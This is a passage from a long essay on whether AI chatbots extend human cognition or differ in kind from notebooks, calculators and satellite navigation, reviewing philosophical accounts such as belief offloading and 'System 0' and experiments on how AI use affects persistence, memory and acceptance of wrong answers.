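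Nyholm leans towards the view that AI really enhances a person only if the person deserves credit for the result. People usually earn praise by showing effort or talent, or by giving something up, and the man at the board did none of these. Nyholm takes the same view of a student who hands in a chatbot's essay. He finds it easier to say that AI enhances a group, because a group's abilities were never just the natural intelligence of one member.

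Credit can also vary by degree. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who means well but bullies his teammates when anxiety overwhelms him. An AI smartwatch detects the signs and reminds him to calm down, and they ask whether he now deserves less praise for controlling himself. He seems to deserve more credit than the man at the Go board, since he wanted to behave well before he had the watch and still has to act on its warning. But credit is an imperfect guide to ability, since someone who took a pill that doubled her memory would remember more without having earned it.

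### When the system suggests what she wants

In all these cases, the user already has a question or a task. A writing assistant that suggests the next few words can influence her thinking earlier, while she is still working out what she thinks. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the result "midtended" cognition, a word they coined for something between intended and extended. It happens when a system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, while the person keeps some sense of being its author. In their first example, which involves no AI, someone calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague says "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it as the word he had wanted. In the cases they care about, an AI system takes the colleague's role.

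Midtended cognition works at the level of single words or notes. Jazz musicians do something similar without AI when they improvise together, and programmers come close to it when they let software complete their code as they type. Asking a chatbot for a whole page doesn't count, because the person and the chatbot are exchanging complete pieces of text, as people do in conversation.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that the usual conditions for an extended mind assume a passive tool. Smooth use of such a tool is a sign that it responds only to the user. They contrast this with a smart racket, which might feel like part of a player's body while anticipating her strokes and changing them on a scale she is not fully aware of. A system could therefore feel most like part of the user when it is steering her.

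Suppose the woman is writing to her surgeon and has typed "I would rather". The assistant suggests "wait until the spring", which sounds right, so she keeps it. She had not accepted this before, so it fails the fourth condition, but she recognises it as what she meant. She can't tell from that feeling of recognition whether she already had the wish, because "have it done soon" might have sounded right as well.

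Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo recognize this problem and list several reasons why people adopt a suggestion. It may be what they were about to choose anyway, but they may also adopt it out of laziness or a fear that their own words would be worse. They also imagine a diner hesitating over the wine when his AI glasses name one that suits the fish, the hot day and his taste. Two other wines on the list would have suited him equally well, but the suggested brand had paid for the promotion. Otto's notebook fitted him closely because he had written it himself, but when a company tailors the suggestions, a close fit no longer shows that the user is in control.

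### When the company withdraws the model

A company can also change or withdraw a model for all its users at once. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) describes the switch as immediate and not optional, and users protested under hashtags such as #keep4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) cites an estimate of 800,000 people affected.

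Such withdrawals have become routine. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Organisations that depend on an older model can keep it for "a limited transition period", according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

The protesters objected for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts. About 13 per cent showed signs of practical dependence, such as having built the model into one's work, about 27 per cent showed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 6.3 per cent showed both. Some users complained of losing, without warning, a system they had worked hard to tune. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

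*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. Bye and Kuhlmann object to this kind of interpretation. They argue that commentators treated users' statements as symptoms of dependency, when they were testimony about something that had mattered to them. Since the posts contain both practical complaints and attachment, neither account fits every user.

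The extended mind thesis also fits one kind of complaint better than the other. Someone who misses a companion is describing another party she talked to, not a part of herself. Users who had shaped the model to their work and relied on it daily come closer to the case Clark and Chalmers raised when they suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings can be as serious as interfering with the person.

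How far that suggestion applies depends on what the company has changed. If the woman uses the chatbot without memory, a new model will give different answers to questions she has not yet asked. None of her beliefs were stored there, so she has lost a tool, though perhaps a very good one. If the company instead replaces the model behind the assistant that holds her diary, every entry might survive, but the new model's summary might omit the tablet that upset her stomach. That is more like someone editing Otto's notebook, and it would be worse if nobody told her, because she would go on trusting the summary. A withdrawal is at least visible, and OpenAI's roughly two weeks' notice in 2026 gave people some time to prepare.

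The philosopher Neil Levy, whom Nyholm quotes, argues that if the mind extends beyond the skull, altering someone's surroundings is no different in principle from altering her brain, so long as the effect on her thinking is the same. By that standard, a user who can move to another model in an afternoon has been inconvenienced, but the harm is much more serious for a user who had no other way to manage her work.

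If Clark is right that a notebook isn't part of its user's mind when the user is wary of it, the frequent replacement of AI models also makes it less likely that these systems were ever part of their users' minds. Anyone who knows that a company may alter its model at any time has a permanent reason to be wary. If the woman takes that reason seriously, she will keep her own copy of the diary and compare the assistant's summaries with it.

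## Is handing over a judgement different from handing over a memory?

When the woman compares the assistant's summary with her diary, she can see whether it has left out the tablet that upset her stomach. If the assistant advises her to put off the operation, she has no record to compare the advice with. To check it, she would have to weigh the two treatments herself, which is what she wanted help with.

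Between a stored note and a recommendation there are many other uses of tools. The table below puts six in order of how much the tool contributes:

| Tool | What she supplies | What the tool adds | How she could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping list | The items | Nothing | Look in the cupboard |
| Calculator | 14 physiotherapy sessions at £45 | The total, £630 | Work it out on paper |
| Satellite navigation | The clinic's address | A route | Look at a map |
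| Search engine | A few words about knees | A choice and ranking of pages | Read the pages, though not the ones it left out |
| Chatbot asked for a summary | Three articles on knee operations | A choice of which points matter | Read the articles |
| Chatbot asked what to do | Her situation | A weighing of the options and a conclusion | Weigh them herself, or ask someone else |

If each step in this series is small, AI continues a change that began with calculators and maps, but if one step is much larger than the others, whether AI differs in kind depends on where that step comes.

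### What a calculator leaves to its user

A shopping list contains only what she wrote on it, but the calculator gives her an answer she didn't already know. The first clear break in the series, from storing to delegating, therefore comes between the list and the calculator. People were using calculators decades before chatbots, so this break can't be what makes AI new.

Even with the calculator, she does much of the thinking herself. The calculator follows a fixed rule that she learned at school, so she can check the total by adding £450 for ten sessions to £180 for the other four. She also framed the question by deciding that the cost mattered, and she still has to judge whether £630 is too much to pay for a better knee.

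Whether a question has an agreed standard for a right answer matters more than whether people can check the answer. Checking alone doesn't separate calculators from AI, since few people could work out a square root to six decimal places by hand, and anyone with a pencil can check a chatbot's multiplication. Multiplication has an agreed standard, and so does a route to the clinic, once the patient has said whether she wants the quickest or the shortest. "Should I have the operation?" has none until someone decides how much a summer of walking counts against a small risk of complications. Two people could agree on every medical fact and still answer differently because they care about different things.

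Tools well above the last row of the table already influence what counts as important. A search engine ranks pages by criteria that she didn't choose, and a chatbot's summary leaves out whatever the chatbot treats as unimportant. In this respect the tools differ only in degree. Tools that deliver conclusions aren't new either, since satellite navigation tells drivers to turn left and they usually do. But when she asks a chatbot what to do without telling it her priorities, it both sets the priorities and draws the conclusion. That combination is the best candidate for a second break.

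But this second break separates some uses of a chatbot from others. If the woman says that she minds losing the summer more than she fears the anaesthetic, and asks which treatment suits her better, she has set the standard herself, as a driver does when she chooses to avoid tolls. Her friend the nurse also decides what matters and draws a conclusion when she says what she would do in the woman's place, so the break doesn't separate AI from people, even if it separates AI from notebooks.

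### Complementary and substitutive tools

Tools for thinking can also be divided by what happens to the user's own effort. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, use Fasoli's three types. A complementary tool helps with something a person could also do without it, as pencil and paper help with a sum. A substitutive tool takes over the work that the task requires, as satellite navigation replaces a driver's sense of direction. A constitutive tool is one that the task can't be done without, such as a text for reading.

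The same object can be of more than one type, depending on how it is used. If a tourist studies a map before setting off and checks her phone only to confirm a turning, the phone complements her sense of direction. A chatbot substitutes for a student if it writes her essay, but complements her if it suggests some ideas and leaves the writing to her. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias conclude that researchers should study a tool together with its use, because neither alone shows whether the tool helps or harms learning.

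They nevertheless think generative AI is typically substitutive, because it can produce a finished piece of work from a short instruction. They cite a survey of US college students by Wang and colleagues. Over half said they simply asked a chatbot to solve the problem, and 38 per cent said they copied and pasted it in.

Their main example of a complementary use is feedback. In a system built by Guo and colleagues, a science student first writes an answer, one chatbot drafts comments on it, and another checks those comments for undeserved praise and for claims that go beyond what the student wrote. The two chatbots together produced about 14 per cent less undeserved praise and about 20 per cent fewer unsupported claims than a single chatbot. Another of their examples is a chatbot by Dickerson that asks a learner what courage is and keeps challenging her answers.

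But whether a tool is complementary depends on the task. The feedback system leaves the writing to the student but takes over judging whether it is good, which students also need to learn to do. Similarly, a calculator replaces a person's multiplication but complements their budgeting. The distinction between complementary and substitutive tools is useful to a teacher who knows which skill a lesson is for. It doesn't separate AI from earlier tools, because satellite navigation is already substitutive and a chatbot needn't be.

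The classification also bears on the extended mind thesis. Pritchard argued in 2016 that worries about technology weakening students' minds arise only for people who think the mind is confined to the body. On his view, if the tool is part of the student's mind, using it extends her abilities. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias accept the thesis but reject this conclusion. They think a mind can extend into a tool and be worse off for it, for instance when a student hands the tool her whole assignment and learns nothing.

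But to say what she handed over, we have to distinguish her from the tool. De Stefano, in *Rethinking Alsberg*, argues that this becomes difficult if the two form a single system, and reports that Clark himself regards the problem as unresolved. De Stefano prefers the approach of Paul Alsberg, a German physician and philosopher who argued in 1922 that tools replace parts of the body and remain outside it. On Alsberg's account, the hammer drives in the nail and the hand only operates the hammer. The more a tool can do, the less the organ it replaces has to do. De Stefano treats language models as intensifying this very old process, so he is among those who see a difference of degree rather than kind.

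### Belief offloading

To distinguish handing over a judgement from handing over a memory, Guingrich and colleagues look at what the user ends up believing. Their definition of belief offloading covers retrieving a belief from an outside source as well as forming, maintaining or revising one, whether or not the user intends to. They regard it as a special case of cognitive offloading. In their view, a belief differs from a phone number because it is a commitment as well as information. It guides what a person does, and others can hold her answerable for it.

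An interaction counts as belief offloading if it meets three conditions:

1. **Dependence.** The person comes to believe something at least partly because of how the system framed, combined or recommended it. She doesn't have to notice this, and may feel that she thought of it herself.
2. **Commitment or action.** She goes on to endorse the belief, reason from it or act on it.
3. **Sustained conformity.** Her later reasoning and actions stay in line with what the system originally told her.

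In their main example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot which grocery store to go to, and it suggests Waitrose, a British supermarket with a "posh" reputation. The newcomer starts shopping there regularly. Over time other people come to see the newcomer as part of a posh set, and so does the newcomer, who never endorsed that identity and might otherwise have chosen ALDI, a cheaper chain. Months later a friend points out that most of their friends shop at ALDI.

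Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with a user who asks for a nearby shop with good prices and good quality. The chatbot replies that Waitrose is closest and people often rate its products more highly, but that ALDI is cheaper and only slightly further away. The user picks ALDI. Guingrich and colleagues count this only as cognitive offloading, because the user has handed over the search and the price comparison but kept the decision. This user's question also specified what mattered, while the other user left that to the chatbot.

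The supermarket matters to them because of how they think beliefs fit together. They use BENDING, a psychological model that Vlasceanu and colleagues described in 2024. It treats a person's beliefs as a network that also includes evidence and perceived norms, meaning what the person thinks others do or expect. When one belief changes, the beliefs tied to it shift too, and the stronger the tie, the more they shift. A change to a belief with many ties can therefore spread through the network, while a change to an isolated belief may affect nothing else.

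For example, someone might ask a chatbot to help word a message about a partner's behaviour, and the chatbot might draft it but also remark that the partner was inconsiderate. The user might then come to believe that the partner doesn't respect them, start an argument, and keep making decisions about the relationship based on that belief. It may also lead them to form other beliefs about the partner. A belief about which news sources are reliable could affect even more of the user's beliefs, because they would then accept other claims from those sources without checking them.

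In the knee example, if the assistant tells the woman that her physiotherapy class starts at ten, she will turn up on time and little else will change. If it tells her that surgery is for people who have given up, and she believes it, this could affect how she hears her surgeon, what she says to a friend with a bad hip, and how she feels about herself if she later has the operation. The network model explains why the second belief matters more, even if the assistant gave her both in one sentence.

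The account is less clear about where belief offloading starts. Guingrich and colleagues first say that an event counts if and only if it meets all three conditions. They later say that the first two may be enough, and that the third marks the point where the new belief has become stable. On the strict version, a newcomer who visits Waitrose once and then forgets about it hasn't offloaded a belief. On the looser version, anyone who has ever acted on a chatbot's suggestion may have done so. In a footnote they call belief offloading "graded", which seems the best reading, but then the conditions describe degrees of offloading and don't settle where it starts.

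The definition and the conditions also don't quite match at the other end of the series. The definition includes using something to retrieve a belief, as Otto does with his notebook. The dependence condition excludes him because it requires that the person not merely recall the belief through the outside system. This exclusion is sensible, since it keeps stored memories apart from delegated judgements.

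The calculator is harder to exclude. The woman believes that the sessions cost £630 because the calculator displayed that total, she budgets accordingly, and she still believes it a month later. Guingrich and colleagues would presumably reply that a total is "basic information", but they don't say exactly how to tell that from the "belief-laden" kind. One possible distinction, which is not part of their account, is that a total has an agreed standard of correctness and a recommendation often doesn't.

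### Newspapers, priests and parties

The definition covers agents and institutions as well as tools, so the conditions should apply to people too, and they do. A man reads an editorial against a new tax, comes to think the tax unfair, votes accordingly and holds the same opinion ten years later. A woman asks her priest whether to forgive her brother, forgives him because the priest advised it, and thinks differently about family quarrels from then on. A party member who has never thought about fishing quotas adopts the party's position on them and defends it at dinner. All three have formed beliefs that depend on an outside source, acted on them and kept them.

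Guingrich and colleagues try to separate AI from ordinary testimony by saying that the AI generates or frames a claim in a way the user wouldn't have arrived at alone, rather than just passing on a belief that someone else holds. But the priest may also think of something new to say to this woman, and a party committee can draft a compromise on fishing that none of its members believed beforehand.

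Guingrich and colleagues also distinguish language models from books, media and search engines, because people converse with a model and it adapts its replies to each user. This separates a chatbot from a newspaper but not from a good priest, who also converses and adapts. Unlike a priest, though, a chatbot can talk privately with millions of people at once. A party leaflet can also reach millions, but it can't reply to them. The combination of wide reach and personal attention is new, although neither is new on its own, and Guingrich and colleagues say that the size and direction of its effects on people's beliefs are still empirical questions.

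Their conditions therefore separate judgements from memories better than they separate AI from human sources. Someone could use them to show that asking a chatbot for its opinion differs in kind from rereading a diary, but she would also have to accept that asking a priest for his opinion differs from it in the same way.

### A further system of thought?

Some psychologists have proposed that AI adds a new part to human thinking. They start from a division, popularised by Daniel Kahneman, between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. The woman uses System 1 when she winces at the word "surgery" and System 2 when she works through the recovery times.

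In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) add a "system 0", made up of data-driven AI systems and people's interactions with them. They gave it the number zero because they see it as a layer beneath the other two, a "preprocessor" that shapes what reaches a person's intuition and deliberation. If the woman's phone shows her four of the eleven clinics in her town, she may compare those four carefully and never consider the other seven.

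This influence is real, and a notebook has little of it, but it predates chatbots. Riva and Chiriatti (2024), in *AI Is Changing the Way We Think*, give weather apps and Google Maps as examples alongside ChatGPT, and Università Cattolica's *The case for human AI interaction as system 0 thinking* includes search engines. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) counts all external supports for thinking, including older technologies and media. By that definition, Otto's notebook is also part of System 0, so the term no longer distinguishes notes from AI. *Position* (2026) calls System 0 a useful idea but a theoretical proposal that still lacks direct empirical validation.

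Shaw and Nave propose a "System 3" instead, which they define as outside the nervous system, automated, dependent on large amounts of data, and responsive to changes in the user and the surroundings. Whereas System 0 affects what a person thinks about, System 3 can supply the answer. It might do this before she has an intuition, or save her from having to deliberate. It can also make her think harder, for example by pointing out a contradiction or giving an answer surprising enough that she checks it.

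A pocket calculator isn't part of System 3, because it depends on a rule, not on data. Satellite navigation with live traffic reports seems to have all four properties, and Shaw and Nave mention following Google Maps as a way of delegating reasoning. So System 3, like System 0, starts partway through the series.

Their distinction between offloading and cognitive surrender depends instead on whether the user keeps evaluating what the system tells her. Many of their participants adopted the chatbot's answers even when the researchers had arranged for those answers to be wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot to convert her weight into kilograms is offloading, while drivers who follow their satellite navigation onto a closed road have arguably surrendered to it. Surrender is not always a mistake. Wharton Executive Education (2026) notes that deferring can be entirely rational in well-defined tasks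 where the AI is more accurate.

Calling AI a "system" probably doesn't show that it differs in kind from other outside influences. Systems 1 and 2 are types of process within one person. A domineering relative can also overrule someone's intuitions and spare her the trouble of deliberating, but psychologists haven't added another system to account for this. Shaw and Nave could reply that an AI is automated and available on demand, which is true and may well matter, but the same is true of a search engine. The labels aren't settled either. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) uses "System 0" for bodily processes that come before thought and "System 3" for the collective intelligence of a society.

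Other researchers doubt that the change is so deep. In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind?* (Communications of the ACM), Jara-Ettinger asks whether people who don't use ChatGPT are fundamentally different from those who do. He adds that people have feared each new advance would erode critical thinking, and that "it hasn't quite happened". This record is somewhat reassuring, but only if AI takes over the same kind of work as earlier tools did.

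### Is there a fixed amount of thinking to do?

In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, the writer Andy Masley argues that thinking usually leads to more things to think about. He thinks much of the worry about chatbots rests on the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of thinking to do, so that a chatbot must make its users think less. The name, which he credits to Louis Anslow, adapts economists' "lump of labour fallacy", the false idea that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so that any work done by a machine or an immigrant leaves less for everyone else.

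Masley gives the example of watching a film. The viewer could have made up a story herself, but she lets other people do the writing, the music and the lighting. Nobody calls her lazy, and the film may give her far more to think about than her own story would have. Doors and supermarkets also save people thought, because their designers made them work in familiar ways. Masley uses chatbots as research assistants to find sources, which he then reads and checks himself, and he points out that nobody expects a human research assistant to make a scholar stupid.

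He doesn't defend all outsourcing. He thinks it is bad to outsource thinking when:

- it builds tacit knowledge that the person will need later, as homework does;
- it expresses care for someone else;
- it is a valuable experience in itself;
- faking it would deceive someone, as on a dating app;
- the problem is extremely important to get right and the person doesn't fully trust whoever is taking it on.

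None of these exceptions is specific to AI. Masley says using a chatbot for homework is bad for the same reason as hiring someone to sit in class for you, so his argument supports the view that AI continues an old practice. But his examples mostly come from the earlier part of the series. The film-makers don't tell him what to think of the film, and he says he wouldn't want to outsource his thoughts after watching it. He reads the sources his chatbot finds, and he doesn't hand high-stakes decisions to chatbots. In practice he stops at about the point where a tool would start making the judgements that matter to him.

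Husom (2026), in *Outsourcing thinking*, accepts Masley's list almost entirely but thinks the exceptions cover far more of life. Masley's example of deception is the dating app, but Husom thinks people expect the sender of any personal message to have chosen the words, and that changing the words changes the meaning. He exempts what he calls functional text, such as recipes and computer code. Masley wants to keep experiences worth having, and Husom replies that planning a holiday can be one, although AI companies advertise it as a chore their chatbots can remove.

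Their largest disagreement is about tacit knowledge. Husom once studied the piano and couldn't understand how jazz players kept inventing new phrases. A tutor told him that the players had memorized many existing tunes through repetition, and that their improvisations grew out of those. He concludes that dull, repetitive work often builds the knowledge that interesting work depends on. If a chatbot did all the administration on his research projects perfectly, he would have more time for research but would lose some of his sense of owning the projects and some of the basis for his larger decisions about them.

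Husom agrees that nobody needs to fear using up a fixed pool of thoughts, but he thinks it is also a fallacy to suppose that it doesn't matter what people think about as long as they think about something. A reader who commented on Masley's post made a similar point with the labour analogy. Machines increased the total amount of physical work done, yet many people now get so little exercise from their jobs that they have to go running.

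Masley seems right that outsourcing need not reduce the total amount of thinking, but a person could think just as much as before and still lose practice at something she needs. Husom's claim that people always lose something when they automate a task is too weak to show which tasks they should keep. For example, a cook who follows a recipe loses some practice at inventing dishes, but may reasonably not care.

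Husom's jazz example also makes the line between memory and judgement less clear than the table suggests. He argues that people, unlike computers, can't separate storing knowledge from using it, since learning things by heart is part of learning to use them. Writing down her bad nights for a year may have taught the woman how much pain she can put up with, which she would need to know to choose between the treatments. If an app had recorded her sleep automatically, she would have handed over only a memory, but might still have found the judgement harder.

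## Do memory aids and AI change people's abilities differently?

Researchers usually test whether a tool causes people to lose an ability by letting some people use it, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it. If the first group does worse, its members may have lost some of the ability, or they may just have had less practice. A pupil who gets a chatbot to do her fractions may never learn them, while a doctor who relies on software for years could lose a skill she once had. In both cases, the damage might be limited to one skill and not affect basic capacities such as attention and working memory, which is the ability to hold a few things in mind at once.

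Notes also have drawbacks, as in Richmond's example of a shopper who leaves her list at home. The comparison therefore depends on whether AI has drawbacks of a different kind.

### What memory aids do to memory

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) summarises three 2021 experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, on how offloading affects memory. Offloading improved performance on the task but lowered scores on an unexpected memory test. When the researchers told people about the test in advance and made them offload anyway, this drop in scores almost disappeared. People could still remember while using the aid, so most of the drop seems to have come from their not trying to remember things they didn't expect to need.

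According to *Doom Researching*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported in 2011 that people who expect to have access to information later may remember where to find it better than the information itself. Couples do something similar when one partner keeps track of birthdays and the other of bills. Psychologists call this transactive memory, a group's shared memory in which each member knows who knows what. In 2018, other researchers failed to replicate one of the experiments in the 2011 paper, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on that paper alone.

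People can put the effort that an aid saves into something else. Storm and Stone found in 2015 that saving one computer file helped people learn the contents of the next. The woman with the worn knee may forget the names of the tablets that upset her stomach if she writes them down before seeing the surgeon, but she may take in more of what he says.

Taking photographs, like saving files, can make people remember less of what they recorded. Frankel describes a 2018 study in which people who photographed objects in a museum were worse at remembering what had been on display. In all these studies, people remembered less of what they had stored elsewhere. None of them showed that storing things damages memory in general, and Storm and Stone's result suggests the opposite.

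### Calculators and satellite navigation

Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. This suggests that delegating a task does not always weaken the skill involved. However, these pupils presumably also had arithmetic lessons and a teacher who sometimes told them to put the calculator away.

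Satellite navigation has a worse record. Margondai and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, which found that habitual users had poorer spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. The poorer memory could be partly because people with a poor sense of direction use navigation more. That explains the steeper decline less well, unless the people who came to rely on navigation were those whose memory had already begun to fade. Drivers also have no teacher to make them sometimes navigate without it.

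Delegating thinking therefore had mixed effects before chatbots existed. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative AI will turn out as well as calculators and writing did.

### When the assistant disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems, which started with problems like 5/6 − 1/3 and became harder. Some participants had a chatbot running GPT-5 beside the problems. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The control group did all 15 problems without help. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't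 depend on getting the answers right.

The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, after the chatbot had gone:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
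| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group. People who couldn't do fractions could get correct answers from the chatbot, so the AI group probably kept more of them. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before anyone could use the chatbot and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that people do worse after using AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up sooner.

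How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups, although they had done about equally well on the opening test.

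Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people give up. Someone who has just seen a chatbot finish a dozen problems in seconds may find the next one slow and tiresome. She also had no chance to discover that she could have solved the earlier ones herself. The researchers regard AI as a new kind of support because it solves almost anything, rarely refuses and answers instantly.

A calculator that handles fractions, like an AI chatbot, gives instant answers on demand. By the time of the test, the control group had worked through a dozen problems, while many people in the AI group had done few or none. A fraction calculator would have deprived them of the same practice, but no group had one. The experiments therefore show that people do worse after a tool has done their work for them, but not that the tool has to be an AI. AI clearly can do a wider range of work, since the same chatbot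 can do the fractions and answer the reading questions.

The second experiment also comes close to a comparison with notes, though Liu and colleagues didn't intend one. To make the two groups' screens alike, they gave the control group a panel of worked solutions to the three opening problems, and removed it when they removed the other group's chatbot. The panel stored information, as notes do, and losing it did people less harm than losing the chatbot. But it is a poor stand-in for a notebook. The participants hadn't written it and had already seen everything in it, and it covered only the easiest kind of problem, so they had little reason to depend on it.

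A 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in high-school pupils. According to Liu and colleagues, pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but the harm was smaller when the AI guided their work as a tutor. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that guardrails have reversed the harm of unrestricted AI. It also reports that people remembered the material better and produced better work when they had enough time and began a task without full access to AI.

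Results among programmers are more mixed. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* reports that those with an AI assistant scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had let it write the code. A study of 21 people found no major difference in understanding between those with and without AI.

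An AI tutor that made pupils do the work did less damage than a chatbot that did it for them. The damage therefore seems to depend on which part of the work people hand over, rather than on whether they use AI at all.

### Effects over weeks and years

Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes. They say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow or shrink with daily use.

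Two longer trials had conflicting results. alexbaxter1, in *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts*, describes a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which students who had studied with ChatGPT did significantly worse on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied in the traditional way. In *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, 50 undergraduates practised essay writing with or without AI. When they wrote an essay without AI 14 days later, those who had practised with it averaged 6.50 and the others 6.23. With so few students, chance could have hidden a real loss of about one point. The trials also measured different things, and a student can forget the facts she studied but still know how to write an essay.

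Evidence about skilled professionals is harder to get, because few employers would let researchers decide at random who works with AI for a year. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Shaw and Nave cite it as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at diagnosis without it. But the study, which took place in several centres, was observational, so the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI. Something else could have changed over the same period, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients.

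Surveys are even weaker evidence. Gerlich surveyed and interviewed 666 people and found that those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking. Frankel reports that people aged 17 to 25 scored roughly 45 per cent lower than those over 46 and were more likely to say they relied on AI. These are only correlations. People who dislike hard thinking may turn to AI more, and young people may score lower because their critical thinking is still developing. "We don't have the evidence yet," Aaron French, a researcher at Kennesaw State University, told Frankel.

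Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 times they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. That may be a sensible use of effort if the AI was good at the task. The survey couldn't show whether these people would have thought less well without the AI.

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* warns that it is too early to draw an overall conclusion about AI and learning, because researchers have used very different methods and journals tend to publish striking results.

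### Accepting what the tool says

A tool can also mislead people while they still have it, as Risko and colleagues showed for notes in 2019. Frankel reports that volunteers at the University of Waterloo typed out a list of words to help them memorise it, and the researchers secretly added another word. The volunteers were highly confident that this word had been on the list all along. Similarly, Otto probably wouldn't notice if the neighbour changed an entry in his notebook.

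Shaw and Nave tested what people do when an AI gives wrong answers. In their first study, 359 people answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. A well-known question of this type asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people think of 10p, but the answer is 5p. About a third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer to some questions and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

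People working alone got 46 per cent of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71 per cent right on questions where its answer was correct, but only about 32 per cent where its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions and, when it gave them a wrong answer, followed it about four times in five. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those working alone.

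In the second study, some participants had only 30 seconds for each question. The chatbot helped people most when it was right and they were in a hurry. Under this time limit, those who used it at least twice scored 71 per cent where it was right and 12 per cent where it was wrong. People with the same time limit scored 33 per cent on a question without the chatbot.

In the third study, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent among the other participants. Many people could therefore catch the errors when they had a reason to try, but they still accepted most of them. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon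 rather than a complete map" of how people use AI in ordinary life.

Neither Risko's experiment nor these ones showed that people had lost an ability, since nobody tested them afterwards without the tool. But the errors differed in how people could have caught them. To notice an added word, the volunteers would have had to remember the original list, and they had used the list to support their memory. People who accepted a chatbot's answer that the ball costs 10p had failed to reason rather than to remember, because they could have found the mistake from the question itself. If the ball cost 10p, the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20.

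That looks like a relevant difference between AI and older memory aids. But Shaw and Nave had no group that got the same wrong answers from an older source, such as a printed answer sheet. If people had followed the sheet four times in five, the result would show only that people trust chatbots too readily, as they do older sources.

In the first study, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Refractor's *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?* describes an experiment in which 150 business students analysed one business case without AI and then a second, half of them with ChatGPT. ChatGPT helped students who had done poorly on the first case, but those who had done well did worse with it.

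Chatbots may also have an effect that a notebook could hardly have. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less likely to admit that they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money by being accurate. In one study, 310 people answered six questions and could decline any of them. If the woman looks in her diary for anaesthetics and finds no entry, she is reminded that she doesn't know about them, whereas a chatbot will nearly always give her an answer. A search engine will too, however, and *Doom Researching* reports that searching the internet can lead people to mistake what they can find for what they know.

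### AI compared with a search engine

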